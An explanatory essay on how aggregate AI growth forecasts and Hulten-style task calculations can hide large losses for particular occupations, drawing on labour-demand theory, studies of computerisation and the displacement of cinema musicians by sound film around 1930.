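# Aggregate growth forecasts and the concentrated losers from general-purpose technologies

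## What a growth forecast counts and what it leaves out

A general-purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard cases. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that artificial intelligence (AI) appears to have all three features. Such technologies can raise output across an economy for many years. They can also take most of the work away from a single occupation. This causes a concentrated loss, meaning a large fall in income for a small, identifiable group while most people gain a little.

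Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are aggregate forecasts, which give one total or average for a whole economy or a sector. A sector, such as publishing, is all the firms and self-employed people that produce one kind of good or service. Each sector employs people in many occupations, which are kinds of job with their own tasks and skills. Publishers employ editors, illustrators and accountants, and once employed typesetters. A task is a single piece of work within an occupation, such as correcting a proof, that a person or a machine can do. Machines take over tasks, and people earn their living from occupations, but growth figures describe sectors and whole economies, so they can leave out much of what happens to people in particular occupations.

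Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more. Net employment is the number of people in work, and it changes by the difference between jobs gained and jobs lost. If a sector loses 1,000 typesetters and hires 1,200 web designers, its net employment rises by 200.

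AI can already affect some groups of workers more than it affects the economy as a whole. Carollo and colleagues, whose evidence runs mostly to June 2026, find little effect of AI on aggregate productivity or on the US labour market as a whole, but some effect on early-career workers and on "some narrow occupations".

### From tasks to a growth rate

Many current estimates of AI's contribution to growth build on a calculation that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that, to a first approximation, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of GDP. A forecaster can therefore estimate AI's contribution by multiplying the average cost saving on the tasks AI affects by those tasks' share of GDP.

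MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out the inputs. Acemoglu put the tasks that AI could affect at 20% of GDP. That number comes from exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. Many of those tasks are too costly to automate, and Acemoglu took 23% of them to be worth the trouble, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. On these tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value. Hence:

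$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

This is a gain in TFP of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The MIT page lists the calculation with two others of the same form. One is by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also from 2024. The other is by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper that follows three scenarios to 2030.

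| Estimate | Exposed share | Share automated | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.12 |
| The same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 0.51 |
| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 2.10 |

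(A fall of 0.30 in the logarithm of cost is a saving of about 26%, and a fall of 0.80 a saving of about 55%.)

Aghion and Bunel's inputs exceed Acemoglu's by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07. None of these differences is outlandish alone, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their growth forecast is about ten times as large as his.

Estimates differ partly because researchers interpret the same data differently. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, uses the same exposure scores as Acemoglu but estimates that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, rather than 20%. AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work in the scores' middle category of tasks. Acemoglu read that category's score of 0.5 as half the work and excluded those tasks, while Arnon counts them at 70% and also gives more weight to the category above.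 Arnon keeps the 23% figure, assumes that labour savings will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and adds an adoption curve based on earlier technologies such as cloud computing. The study projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

The highest ten-year figure of this type is the 19.9% gain reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). The paper multiplies an exposed share of 19.9% by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The new productivity figure comes from experiments with recent models and projections of further improvement, which is a fair reason to revise a 2024 input. But the calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth automating. Including Acemoglu's 23% for that share reduces the gain to about 4.6%.

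In a November 2025 research note, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken a professional without AI. The time savings implied that US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade, equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP growth, if every part of the economy came to use the models of that date. The estimate left out the time people spend checking the output. Anthropic (2026) lowered the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails.

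Acemoglu's estimate is now dated. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than expected in the 2024 analysis, though adoption in production remained slow. In June, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that large gains from automation are possible but harder to get than people sometimes assume. Aghion's estimate has risen, according to Chen (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, who reported a September speech in which Aghion called 0.68 points a year a lower bound and put the total at about 1.08 once AI also helps to produce new ideas. For GDP growth as a whole, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. Their baseline is well above the 2.5% that the median respondent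 expected in the expert survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

The quarrel behind these numbers is over how much work AI can do, how soon and how cheaply. Who used to do that work does not enter into it. The exact step at which the workers disappear is easiest to see in Anthropic's version, because it begins with single occupations. Programmers, for instance, spend an estimated 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. Written out, the method is:

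$$\text{economy-wide gain} = \sum_{o} w_o \sum_{t} s_{o,t}\, g_{o,t}$$

Here $g_{o,t}$ is the logarithm of the speed-up on task $t$ in occupation $o$, $s_{o,t}$ is the share of working time that the task takes up, and $w_o$ is the occupation's share of all wages. The inner sum gives a figure for each occupation. The outer sum combines these figures, and nobody can recover them from the total. Acemoglu's four-factor version starts with the exposed share of GDP, which is already a total.

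Suppose an occupation earns one ten-thousandth of all wages, and AI cuts the labour its work requires by nine-tenths. The logarithmic gain is 2.3, which, weighted by the occupation's share of wages, adds 0.023% to national productivity. This appears in the forecast as a very small gain, though it may be close to the end of the trade for the people in it.

When a publisher stops paying an illustrator and uses a cheap image generator, the illustrator's lost fee is the publisher's saving, and the formula counts that saving as a gain. The formula also gives the same result whether 100 people each finish a task in 27% less time or a firm keeps 73 of them and dismisses 27. The second case is displacement, the loss of work that follows when a machine takes over tasks people did. The total is correct only if the 27 find equally valuable work elsewhere, which the simple formula assumes.

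### A thousand workers

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers who each earn 100, a new technology raises the incomes of 990 workers by 3 each and cuts the incomes of the other 10 by 60 each. The gains come to 2,970 and the losses to 600, so total income rises from 100,000 to 102,370, or by 2.37%. The total would be the same if every worker had gained 2.37. A forecast of 2.37% growth would be correct in both cases, so readers can't learn from it which one to expect.

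Netting hides the losses by subtracting the 600 from the gains, which leaves a slightly smaller total gain. Averaging hides them further by turning that total into a typical gain of 2.37 per worker, which none of the 1,000 workers gets. The median hides the losses too, because the worker in the middle gains 3, more than the mean.

Adjusting for inequality helps less than one might expect. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes correcting GDP per head for prices and multiplying it by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1. Kandasamy is right that GDP per head doesn't show how income is distributed. But the Gini coefficient measures the whole distribution, so the ruin of ten workers in a thousand hardly changes it. In the example, it rises only from 0 to about 0.006, and with prices unchanged the adjusted index still rises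 by 1.75%.

Breaking the total down by occupation reveals the ten only if the categories are fine enough. If their occupation has its own line, that line shows a fall of 60%. If they are grouped with 200 of the winners, the group's income does not change, because 200 gains of 3 cancel 10 losses of 60. If the group includes more winners than that, its income grows. Real tables often use categories this broad. The main exposure table in Arnon merges 784 occupations into 22 groups. One of them, "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media", combines translators, illustrators and musicians with professional athletes and has an exposure of 45.8%. A separate file from Arnon gives the detailed scores, but they show what AI could do in each occupation, not what its workers will earn.

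The same study gives an early example of how little a decline in a small group of jobs affects total employment. Employment in jobs that AI could do entirely fell sharply in 2024 and stood 0.75% below its 2021 level. Those jobs are about 1% of the total, so the shortfall is less than one job in 10,000 across the economy.

Forecasts can also miss losses that occur between the dates they compare. Suppose the ten workers earn 40 for six years and then retire. Together they have lost 3,600, which is more than the other 990 gained in the first year, but a forecast that compares year zero with year ten includes none of that loss. Arnon's projection runs to 2075, when a translator who was 40 in 2025 would be 90. Long horizons are useful for estimating how much richer a country becomes, since adoption takes decades, but they leave out the years in which people look for other work.

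The wage figures in both Arnon's and Anthropic's estimates come from a US government survey of employers. The survey does not cover the self-employed, so it does not record a freelancer's lost commissions.

### Whether the winners could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the Kaldor-Hicks test for judging whether a change that helps some people and hurts others is an improvement. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Compensation here means any transfer that makes up part or all of a loss. The change that produced the economy of 102,370 passes easily. A levy of about 0.61 on each of the 990 winners, a fifth of what they gained, would raise the 600 needed to bring the ten losers back to 100 and leave each winner with a gain of about 2.39.

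The standard objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test is that it does not require the winners to compensate the losers. If they do, nobody is worse off, and the change already passes the Pareto criterion, which is older and less controversial. The Kaldor-Hicks test makes a difference only when the losers are not fully compensated. An economy in which ten people live on 40 then counts as an improvement because 990 others could have compensated them. The test also treats all money alike. A loss of 60 for one worker weighs the same as a gain of 3 for each of twenty, although the one worker may lose a home and the twenty each get a small pay rise.

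Kaldor's own answer was that economists could establish that a change makes full compensation possible, but whether anyone should receive it was a political question on which they had no special authority. Growth forecasters can give a similar answer, and it is a good one as far as it goes. A finance ministry that wants to know what AI will do to tax revenue needs an estimate of total income first. A list of declining occupations could not produce a result like Arnon's very preliminary estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Acemoglu addressed distribution separately in 2024. As Karger and colleagues summarise his argument, the most plausible outcome was rising productivity with a falling share of income for labour. A forecast of total growth is not wrong for leaving this out, but it is a mistake to read 2.37% as a statement about each worker's prospects.

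The defence is weaker when displaced workers stay out of work, because then the forecast total is wrong too. Korinek and colleagues don't assume that everyone moves smoothly into another job. In their model, workers whose tasks AI takes over must search for work in other occupations, and the results include unemployment as well as GDP. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An aggregate model can evidently include displacement if its builders choose to, but the headline unemployment figure still covers all "cognitive workers", a category broad enough to include both translators and tax lawyers.

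## Why an occupation can collapse while its sector grows

When a publisher buys software that lays out pages, each book takes fewer hours of typesetting. Books also become cheaper to make, so the publisher can cut prices, sell more copies and hire more editors. The software also needs someone to run it, perhaps a designer who has never set type. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain automation through these three effects. Their models treat production as a set of tasks, and technology as a change in how those tasks are divided between machines and people.

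The displacement effect lowers demand for labour. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, because automation lowers costs and prices, which increases sales. The new-task effect also raises demand for labour, because technologies create new kinds of work. *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium* (Baldwin, Haaland and Venables, 2021) summarises this approach as one in which wages depend on the balance between automation and new tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a formula for the case without new tasks. The percentage change in the wage equals the percentage rise in output per worker minus the percentage fall in labour's share of income. If output per worker rises by 5% and labour's share falls by 2%, the wage rises by about 3%.

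That subtraction applies to labour as a whole. With many occupations, the workers who lose automated tasks can be different from those who gain from the productivity effect by supplying the other things the sector needs when it sells more. The productivity effect can also reach well beyond the sector. In the developing economy modelled in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), cheaper AI expands the output of registered firms, and the extra income raises demand for goods that informal workers make without machines.

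New tasks go to people who already have the necessary skills or can learn them quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found about 500,000 job positions in which people described building or adapting AI for their employers. About half of the positions it classed as AI-building were in computer and mathematical occupations. Meanwhile, job advertisements for insurance claims adjusters mentioned document review skills much less often, and few claims adjusters can become machine-learning engineers.

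Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI slowed US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the preceding year, after subtracting the jobs gained where AI helps workers from those lost where it replaces them.

### The Hicks-Marshall condition

Alfred Marshall and John Hicks (the Hicks of the Kaldor-Hicks test) worked out what determines an industry's demand for one kind of labour. Their result uses three quantities. The cost share, $s$, is the fraction of the sector's costs spent on the occupation's pay. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which sales of the sector's product rise when its price falls by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another when their relative prices change. It is zero when firms must use inputs in fixed proportions,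 for example if every page takes the same amount of typesetting whatever typesetters earn.

*The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) derives how labour demand responds to a fall in the wage when the inputs are labour and capital. The same algebra works when the inputs are one occupation and everything else the sector buys. When the occupation's work becomes 1% cheaper, firms substitute it for other inputs, which raises demand for it by $(1-s)\sigma$ percent. The product's price also falls by $s$ percent, so sales rise by $s\varepsilon$ percent and demand for every input rises with them.

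A technology that lets each worker do 1% more makes a unit of work 1% cheaper at an unchanged wage. Firms therefore want $s\varepsilon + (1-s)\sigma$ percent more work, but each worker now supplies 1% more of it. With $L$ for the number of workers and $a$ for what each can do,

$$\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln a} = s\varepsilon + (1-s)\sigma - 1.$$

Employment in the occupation rises only if $s\varepsilon + (1-s)\sigma$ exceeds 1.

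For example, suppose an occupation accounts for a tenth of its sector's costs ($s = 0.1$) and is used in fixed proportions with everything else ($\sigma = 0$). A 1% price cut raises the sector's sales by 2% ($\varepsilon = 2$). The sum is 0.2, far below 1. If a machine doubles the productivity of each worker in the occupation, the sector saves half of that tenth of its costs, so the price falls by 5%. Output rises by about 11%, since $0.95^{-2} \approx 1.108$. Producing 1.108 times as much with workers who are twice as productive takes 0.554 times as many workers, so employment in the occupation falls by about 45%.

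Suppose the sector employs 1,000 people and 100 of them are in this occupation. About 45 of those 100 jobs disappear, while the other 900 grow to 997, in line with output. Total employment in the sector rises by about 5%, to 1,053, and forecasts of the sector's output, productivity and employment would all show growth.

The result is sensitive to all three quantities. The next table doubles the occupation's productivity in four cases, with constant elasticities and unchanged wages.

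| Cost share $s$ | Substitution $\sigma$ | Demand $\varepsilon$ | $s\varepsilon + (1-s)\sigma$ | Jobs in the occupation | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | −45% | +11% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −49% | +3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | +65% | +231% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | +251% | −12% |

Whether higher productivity creates jobs in an occupation depends on the occupation's share of costs as well as the elasticity of demand, though popular accounts usually consider only the elasticity. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and a co-author, 2026) gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine of the workers. If demand is elastic ($\varepsilon$ above 1), the firm hires instead. That rule is correct when the workers' pay is the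 whole cost of a calculator. If an occupation accounts for a tenth of costs and is used in fixed proportions with other inputs, the elasticity would have to be above 10 for even a small productivity gain to create jobs, and above about 13.5 for a doubling of productivity to do so.

Economists have long thought that a small cost share protects an occupation. An employer hardly notices a pay rise for a group that accounts for 2% of costs, so the group can ask for one without losing many jobs. (*Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* discusses the known exception, which arises when employers can replace the group more easily than customers can switch away from the product.) But the small share also means that customers hardly notice when the group becomes twice as productive, so the occupation gets almost no productivity effect of its own.

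A doubling is also a large change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts AI's productivity gain at 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. If workers in the first row of the table gained that much across their whole job, the occupation would shrink by 11–19%.

The condition applies to tools that make the worker more productive. When the improvement is in a machine that competes with the worker, Baldwin and colleagues show that jobs grow only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sigma$, so that extra sales outweigh the switch from people to machines. Easy substitution helps workers when they become more productive but hurts them when a competing machine improves, because firms switch to whichever has become cheaper. Two illustrators may therefore have the same exposure score but opposite prospects if one has a better drawing tablet and the other has a client with an image generator.

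*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates the second situation, in a labour market where AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8, although AI did about a third of the work in every case. In the low-elasticity runs, human employment fell by 21.6 jobs, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through layoffs, so redundancy figures would have left out more than half of the decline.

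Hamermesh's formula holds wages fixed, which makes sense if people can leave for equally good work elsewhere. If they can't, some will accept lower pay to stay, and the loss shows up partly in wages. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, model this for improvements in machines. When an occupation's costs fall relative to another's, its relative wage falls in proportion to

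$$\frac{\sigma - \varepsilon}{\sigma + \kappa - 1},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how easily workers change occupation. (They write $\psi$ for $\varepsilon$.) If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sigma$, the relative wage rises instead. When $\kappa$ is close to 1, people are almost stuck and wages take the blow. When $\kappa$ is very large, relative wages barely move and the occupation simply empties. Those who leave then compete for other jobs, so part of the loss passes to occupations that the machine never touched. Carpena and Galle find that mobility generally falls with age.

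They also use the model to estimate the effects of language models. Real wages rise in every occupation, with the smallest gains for scientific technicians and administrative workers, and total real income rises by 8.7%. But they had to take the demand and substitution elasticities from other research because language models were too new for them to estimate their own. Employment also changes more than relative wages do, so a wage gain for an occupation is a gain for the people who remain in it.

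### Computers and occupations since 1980

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) tested these ideas on computers, an earlier general-purpose technology. It followed 317 US occupations from 1980 to 2013, using census data on employment and surveys of computer use at work. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of computer use. This was also true of routine and middle-wage occupations, which many economists expected computers to eliminate.

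But an occupation grew more slowly when more workers in other occupations in its industry used computers. When both patterns are taken into account, the association between computer use and job growth shrank to 0.45% a year. So jobs were typically threatened more by colleagues in other occupations who used computers than by computers working alone. There were fewer telephone operators and more receptionists, and fewer typesetters and more graphic designers. This matches the last row of the table, where $\sigma$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ and the newly productive occupation grows at the expense of its neighbours.

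These are associations, and causes may run in other directions. Employers gain more from automating an hour of an accountant's time than an hour of a filing clerk's, so computers were used more in well-paid occupations, some of which would have grown anyway. Bessen argues that this does not matter for the question of mass unemployment. If computers were destroying jobs on balance, the occupations that used them heavily should have shrunk whatever else was going on, and they did not. The argument is sound for that purpose, but it offers much less reassurance to workers in particular occupations, such as telephone operators.

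Bessen's best-known cases are weavers and bank tellers. Nineteenth-century machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, yet the number of weavers grew. Cash machines took over much of a teller's work from the 1970s onwards, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and US teller employment grew by 2.0% a year between 2000 and 2013. It has since fallen as customers moved to banking online.

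Bessen argues, in papers from 2018 and 2019, that automation can add jobs for decades and then remove them because demand changes as a market matures. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and each fall in price brought in many new purchases. Once people had plenty of clothes, a further fall sold little extra cloth, and the same kind of productivity gain that had created weaving jobs began to cut them. In terms of the condition, $\varepsilon$ declined until the sum dropped below 1. Demand follows a similar course as incomes rise. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains Bessen's point that richer households may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care.

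An elasticity estimated while a market is young will therefore overstate how responsive demand is later. Demand for films or software may also have plenty of room to grow even when demand for one occupation's contribution to them does not.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Two very different jobs can have the same exposure score. Suppose each job has two equally important tasks. In the first job, AI can do half of each task, while in the second it can do all of one task and none of the other. Both jobs are 50% exposed, but the worker in the second can concentrate on the remaining task.

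Hampole and colleagues measure this difference. If $x_j$ is the exposure of task $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its importance in the job, with the $\alpha_j$ summing to 1, they calculate

$$m = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad C = \sum_j \alpha_j (x_j - m)^2.$$

Both jobs in the example have a mean exposure, $m$, of 0.5. The concentration, $C$, is zero for the first job and 0.25 for the second. The theory predicts that a higher mean lowers demand for an occupation. It also predicts that, for a given mean, a higher concentration raises demand, because workers can shift their time to the tasks that AI does not affect.

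To test this, the researchers linked about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements to publicly traded companies, mainly for 2014 to 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million descriptions of AI uses from the profiles. They then compared each one with about 20,000 task descriptions, and counted a task as exposed to the uses it most resembled.

Companies do not adopt AI at random, so a simple comparison could mix up the effects of AI with those of good management. To separate them, Hampole and colleagues use where companies hired in the past. BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial firms, but between 2005 and 2009 BNY Mellon recruited mostly from universities in and around Pennsylvania and New York, while State Street recruited mostly from New England. If New England's universities later produced more AI specialists, State Street would find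 AI easier to adopt for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

In the preferred estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within a firm by about 14.5% over five years. An equal increase in the concentration of that exposure raised the share by about 7.5%. An occupation that was one standard deviation higher on both would still have lost about 7% of its share. Telemarketers and sales managers had similar mean exposure to software that automates customer service, but the managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model implies smaller losses for sales managers.

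The productivity effect also appeared at the firm level, where a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years. With all three influences combined, the employment share of business and financial occupations fell by 2.2% relative to the average, while that of legal occupations rose by 7.6%. The share of food preparation workers fell by 4.6%, although AI could do almost none of their tasks, because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly than companies that did. Exposure scores alone would not have predicted this loss.

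The estimates show only how occupations fared relative to one another, because the method removes anything that affected the whole economy in a given year. They also stop in 2023, before most of generative AI's spread. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with descriptions of US occupations since 1850. They found that the mean and concentration of exposure had the same opposite effects in every period except 1880–1920, when the census was changing its definitions of occupations. They give the automatic telephone exchange as an example of broad exposure and software that files an economist's expenses as an example of narrow exposure.

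Employment also fell among incumbents, the workers who were already in an occupation when its decline began, so young people choosing other careers does not fully explain the losses. Concentrated exposure helped the youngest incumbents most.

A theory by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb helps explain why narrow automation can be good for a worker. It uses the "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. The value of the output is therefore the quality of each task multiplied together. For example, a worker who splits a day between two tasks and does each at quality 1 has an output of $1 \times 1 = 1$. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.6, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach quality 2. Output then rises by a fifth, to $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, even though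 the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

A worker's pay may rise with output, but how many workers the firm keeps still depends on demand. Imas and a co-author add that employers have a strong reason to automate the last task in a job, because only then can they save the whole wage. They worry more about lorry drivers, whose work consists mostly of one task, than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter on their essay pointed out that workers could become steadily more valuable as their other tasks are automated, then lose the job almost at once when the last task is automated too.

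The effect on an occupation also depends on how hard the automated tasks were. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that automation changes who is qualified for a job. Automating the simpler tasks leaves work that demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it, and pay rises while the number of jobs falls. If machines take over the expert tasks instead, people with less training can enter the occupation, and pay falls while the number of jobs rises. When satellite navigation replaces knowledge of the streets, for example, many more people can drive a taxi. Schmidt and colleagues liken this effect to a change in the supply of workers, whereas concentration affects demand for them. Both can affect the same job at once.

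Employment and pay statistics can therefore each mislead about who loses. An occupation that gains workers after AI takes over its expert tasks looks healthy in employment statistics, even if its existing workers no longer earn a premium for their years of training. Average pay may rise in an occupation that loses half its workers, because the average covers only those who stayed.

### When no tasks are left

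The theory of partial automation depends on some work being left for the worker, and Bessen explicitly assumes that some remains. In his model, if a unit of work consists of four 15-minute tasks, a worker produces one unit an hour. Automating one task completely raises output to 1.33 units an hour, and automating three raises it to four. Automating the fourth as well reduces the labour needed to zero, however much customers buy.

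Lower prices then still raise sales, but the extra sales no longer require anyone from the occupation. A high concentration score no longer helps, because the worker has no remaining task to concentrate on. The Hicks-Marshall condition is also the wrong test, because the technology now competes with the worker instead of making the worker more productive. If customers regard the two as interchangeable, $\sigma$ is effectively infinite and no realistic elasticity of demand can exceed it. People can keep the work only by charging less than the machine costs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a level of AI productivity above which the workers whom AI can replace are no longer employed in producing final goods, while the wages of workers whom AI does not affect rise in step with GDP.

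Suppose the machine does all the work of the 100 in the sector of 1,000 people, at negligible cost. The price falls by 10%, output rises by about 23%, and the other 900 jobs become 1,111. Total employment is 11% higher than before, a better result for the sector than the partial automation that left 55 of the 100 in work.

Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. He also noted that a well-known 2013 study had judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the day, and that none of them had disappeared three years later. This is good evidence against predictions that occupations will soon disappear, but it comes from decades in which machines could do only some of the tasks in most jobs.

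The count also excludes occupations that vanished in other ways. It omits telegraph operators because no machine took over all their tasks; customers switched to the telephone instead. A technology can end an occupation without matching its workers' skills if buyers are content with a product that doesn't require those skills. In that case, even a detailed list of the occupation's tasks would not show that it was at risk.

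## Musicians and typesetters

Cinemas in the mid-1920s needed musicians because films were silent. The smallest had one pianist, and the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75. Cinema had increased the number of theatre musicians in the United States about tenfold, to 22,000 by 1926, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). By 1934 only 4,100 remained. Typesetters lost their work over decades rather than years, but for most of that time the publishers who used their work were growing too.

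### Sound film

In August 1926 Warner Brothers showed *Don Juan* in New York with its music on a disc that ran in step with the projector. The next year Fox demonstrated a system that recorded the sound on the film itself. An orchestra could now record a score once in a studio, and cinemas across the country could play it.

Leiter compares musicians' wages with the price of sound equipment for cinema owners. Fifteen musicians at $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while equipment for a house of 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost at most $15,000. The saved wages would repay the equipment in about four months, before running costs. A cinema of about 1,000 seats paid $9,000. If it employed only a pianist at $40 a week, the saved wages would take more than four years to cover that price. But its customers could go elsewhere to hear a talking picture, and some small cinemas that could not afford to convert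 had to close.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) found that 1,300 cinemas had sound in January 1929 and that 13,128 of 21,993 had it two years later. To count the musicians who had lost their jobs, it used the union's tax records, since every employed member had to pay 2% of income into a defence fund. In the fiscal year 1928–29, 19,780 theatre musicians paid. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. The bureau gave the two-year loss as 9,885, about half the total, although the difference between its own figures is 9,985. Separate records from the union's New York branch showed a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

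Meanwhile, weekly attendance at US cinemas rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to estimates in the *Film Daily* trade annual, *Year book of motion pictures* (1948). The Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Full-time equivalent employees* gives total employment in the film industry from 1929 onward.

| Year | Theatre musicians | Weekly cinema attendance | Film industry jobs |
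|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | 50 million | – |
| 1929 | 19,780 | 80 million | 142,000 |
| 1930 | 13,860 | 90 million | 143,000 |
| 1931 | 9,795 | 75 million | 140,000 |
| 1933 | – | 60 million | 119,000 |
| 1934 | 4,100 | 70 million | 135,000 |
| 1936 | – | 88 million | 164,000 |

(The figures for musicians in 1929, 1930 and 1931 are for the fiscal years that ended then.)

Between 1929 and 1931, theatres cut nearly 10,000 musicians, but the industry's total employment fell by only 2,000, or 1.4%.

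Projectionists gained the most from the change. A silent film needed one operator and a boy to help, while a sound film needed two licensed operators in most unionised theatres. The big cinema chains told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they had hired more operators than the 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs. The bureau could not check this, and the figures it had suggest a smaller gain. The union representing projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. Its president attributed the whole increase of about 7,700 to projectionists.

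A second study, again by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), counted the staff of every cinema in Washington, D.C. In the 36 theatres that employed union projectionists, the number of people in the projection booths had hardly changed, from 103 to 107, but 34 assistants who used to earn about $15 a week were now full operators earning between $40 and $85. Thirty-eight of the projectionists did not depend on the work because they had another regular job, 18 of them with the government.

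None of this helped the musicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that the new projectionists "did not come from the ranks of the displaced musicians." The two unions had agreed to support each other's strikes, but they had no arrangement for musicians to become projectionists.

Other new work was scarce or went to different people. In April 1929 the *New York Times* argued that the crisis was over because film studios, which used to employ two to four musicians each, now kept whole orchestras. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a film history, quotes the editorial and points out that it ignored how many musicians were unemployed. Leiter puts the new studio jobs at about 200. They paid $500 a week, and only the best players could get them. Radio supported another 500 to 600 musicians in 1931, by the AFM president's estimate. Songwriters did very well, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000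 for the songs in one film, but a cinema pianist could not easily become a successful songwriter.

### How much was the Depression?

The American economy began to collapse in late 1929, so some theatre musicians would probably have lost their jobs even without sound film. The first year of losses is the easiest to attribute to sound film, because attendance was still rising. Of the musicians who disappeared from the tax records over two years, 59% did so in that first year, between 1928–29 and 1929–30. Attendance estimates from the period are rough, but the lower series in *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1935) also rises until 1930 and falls afterwards. Box-office receipts were $1.1 billion in both 1929 and 1930, then halved by 1933.

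The job losses in the second year are harder to explain. Attendance fell by a sixth in 1931, and to save money, owners cut the live variety acts that many theatres had kept alongside the films. The musicians who played for those acts had at first been safe from sound film. Some of them lost their jobs because of the Depression, or because of the Depression and sound film together.

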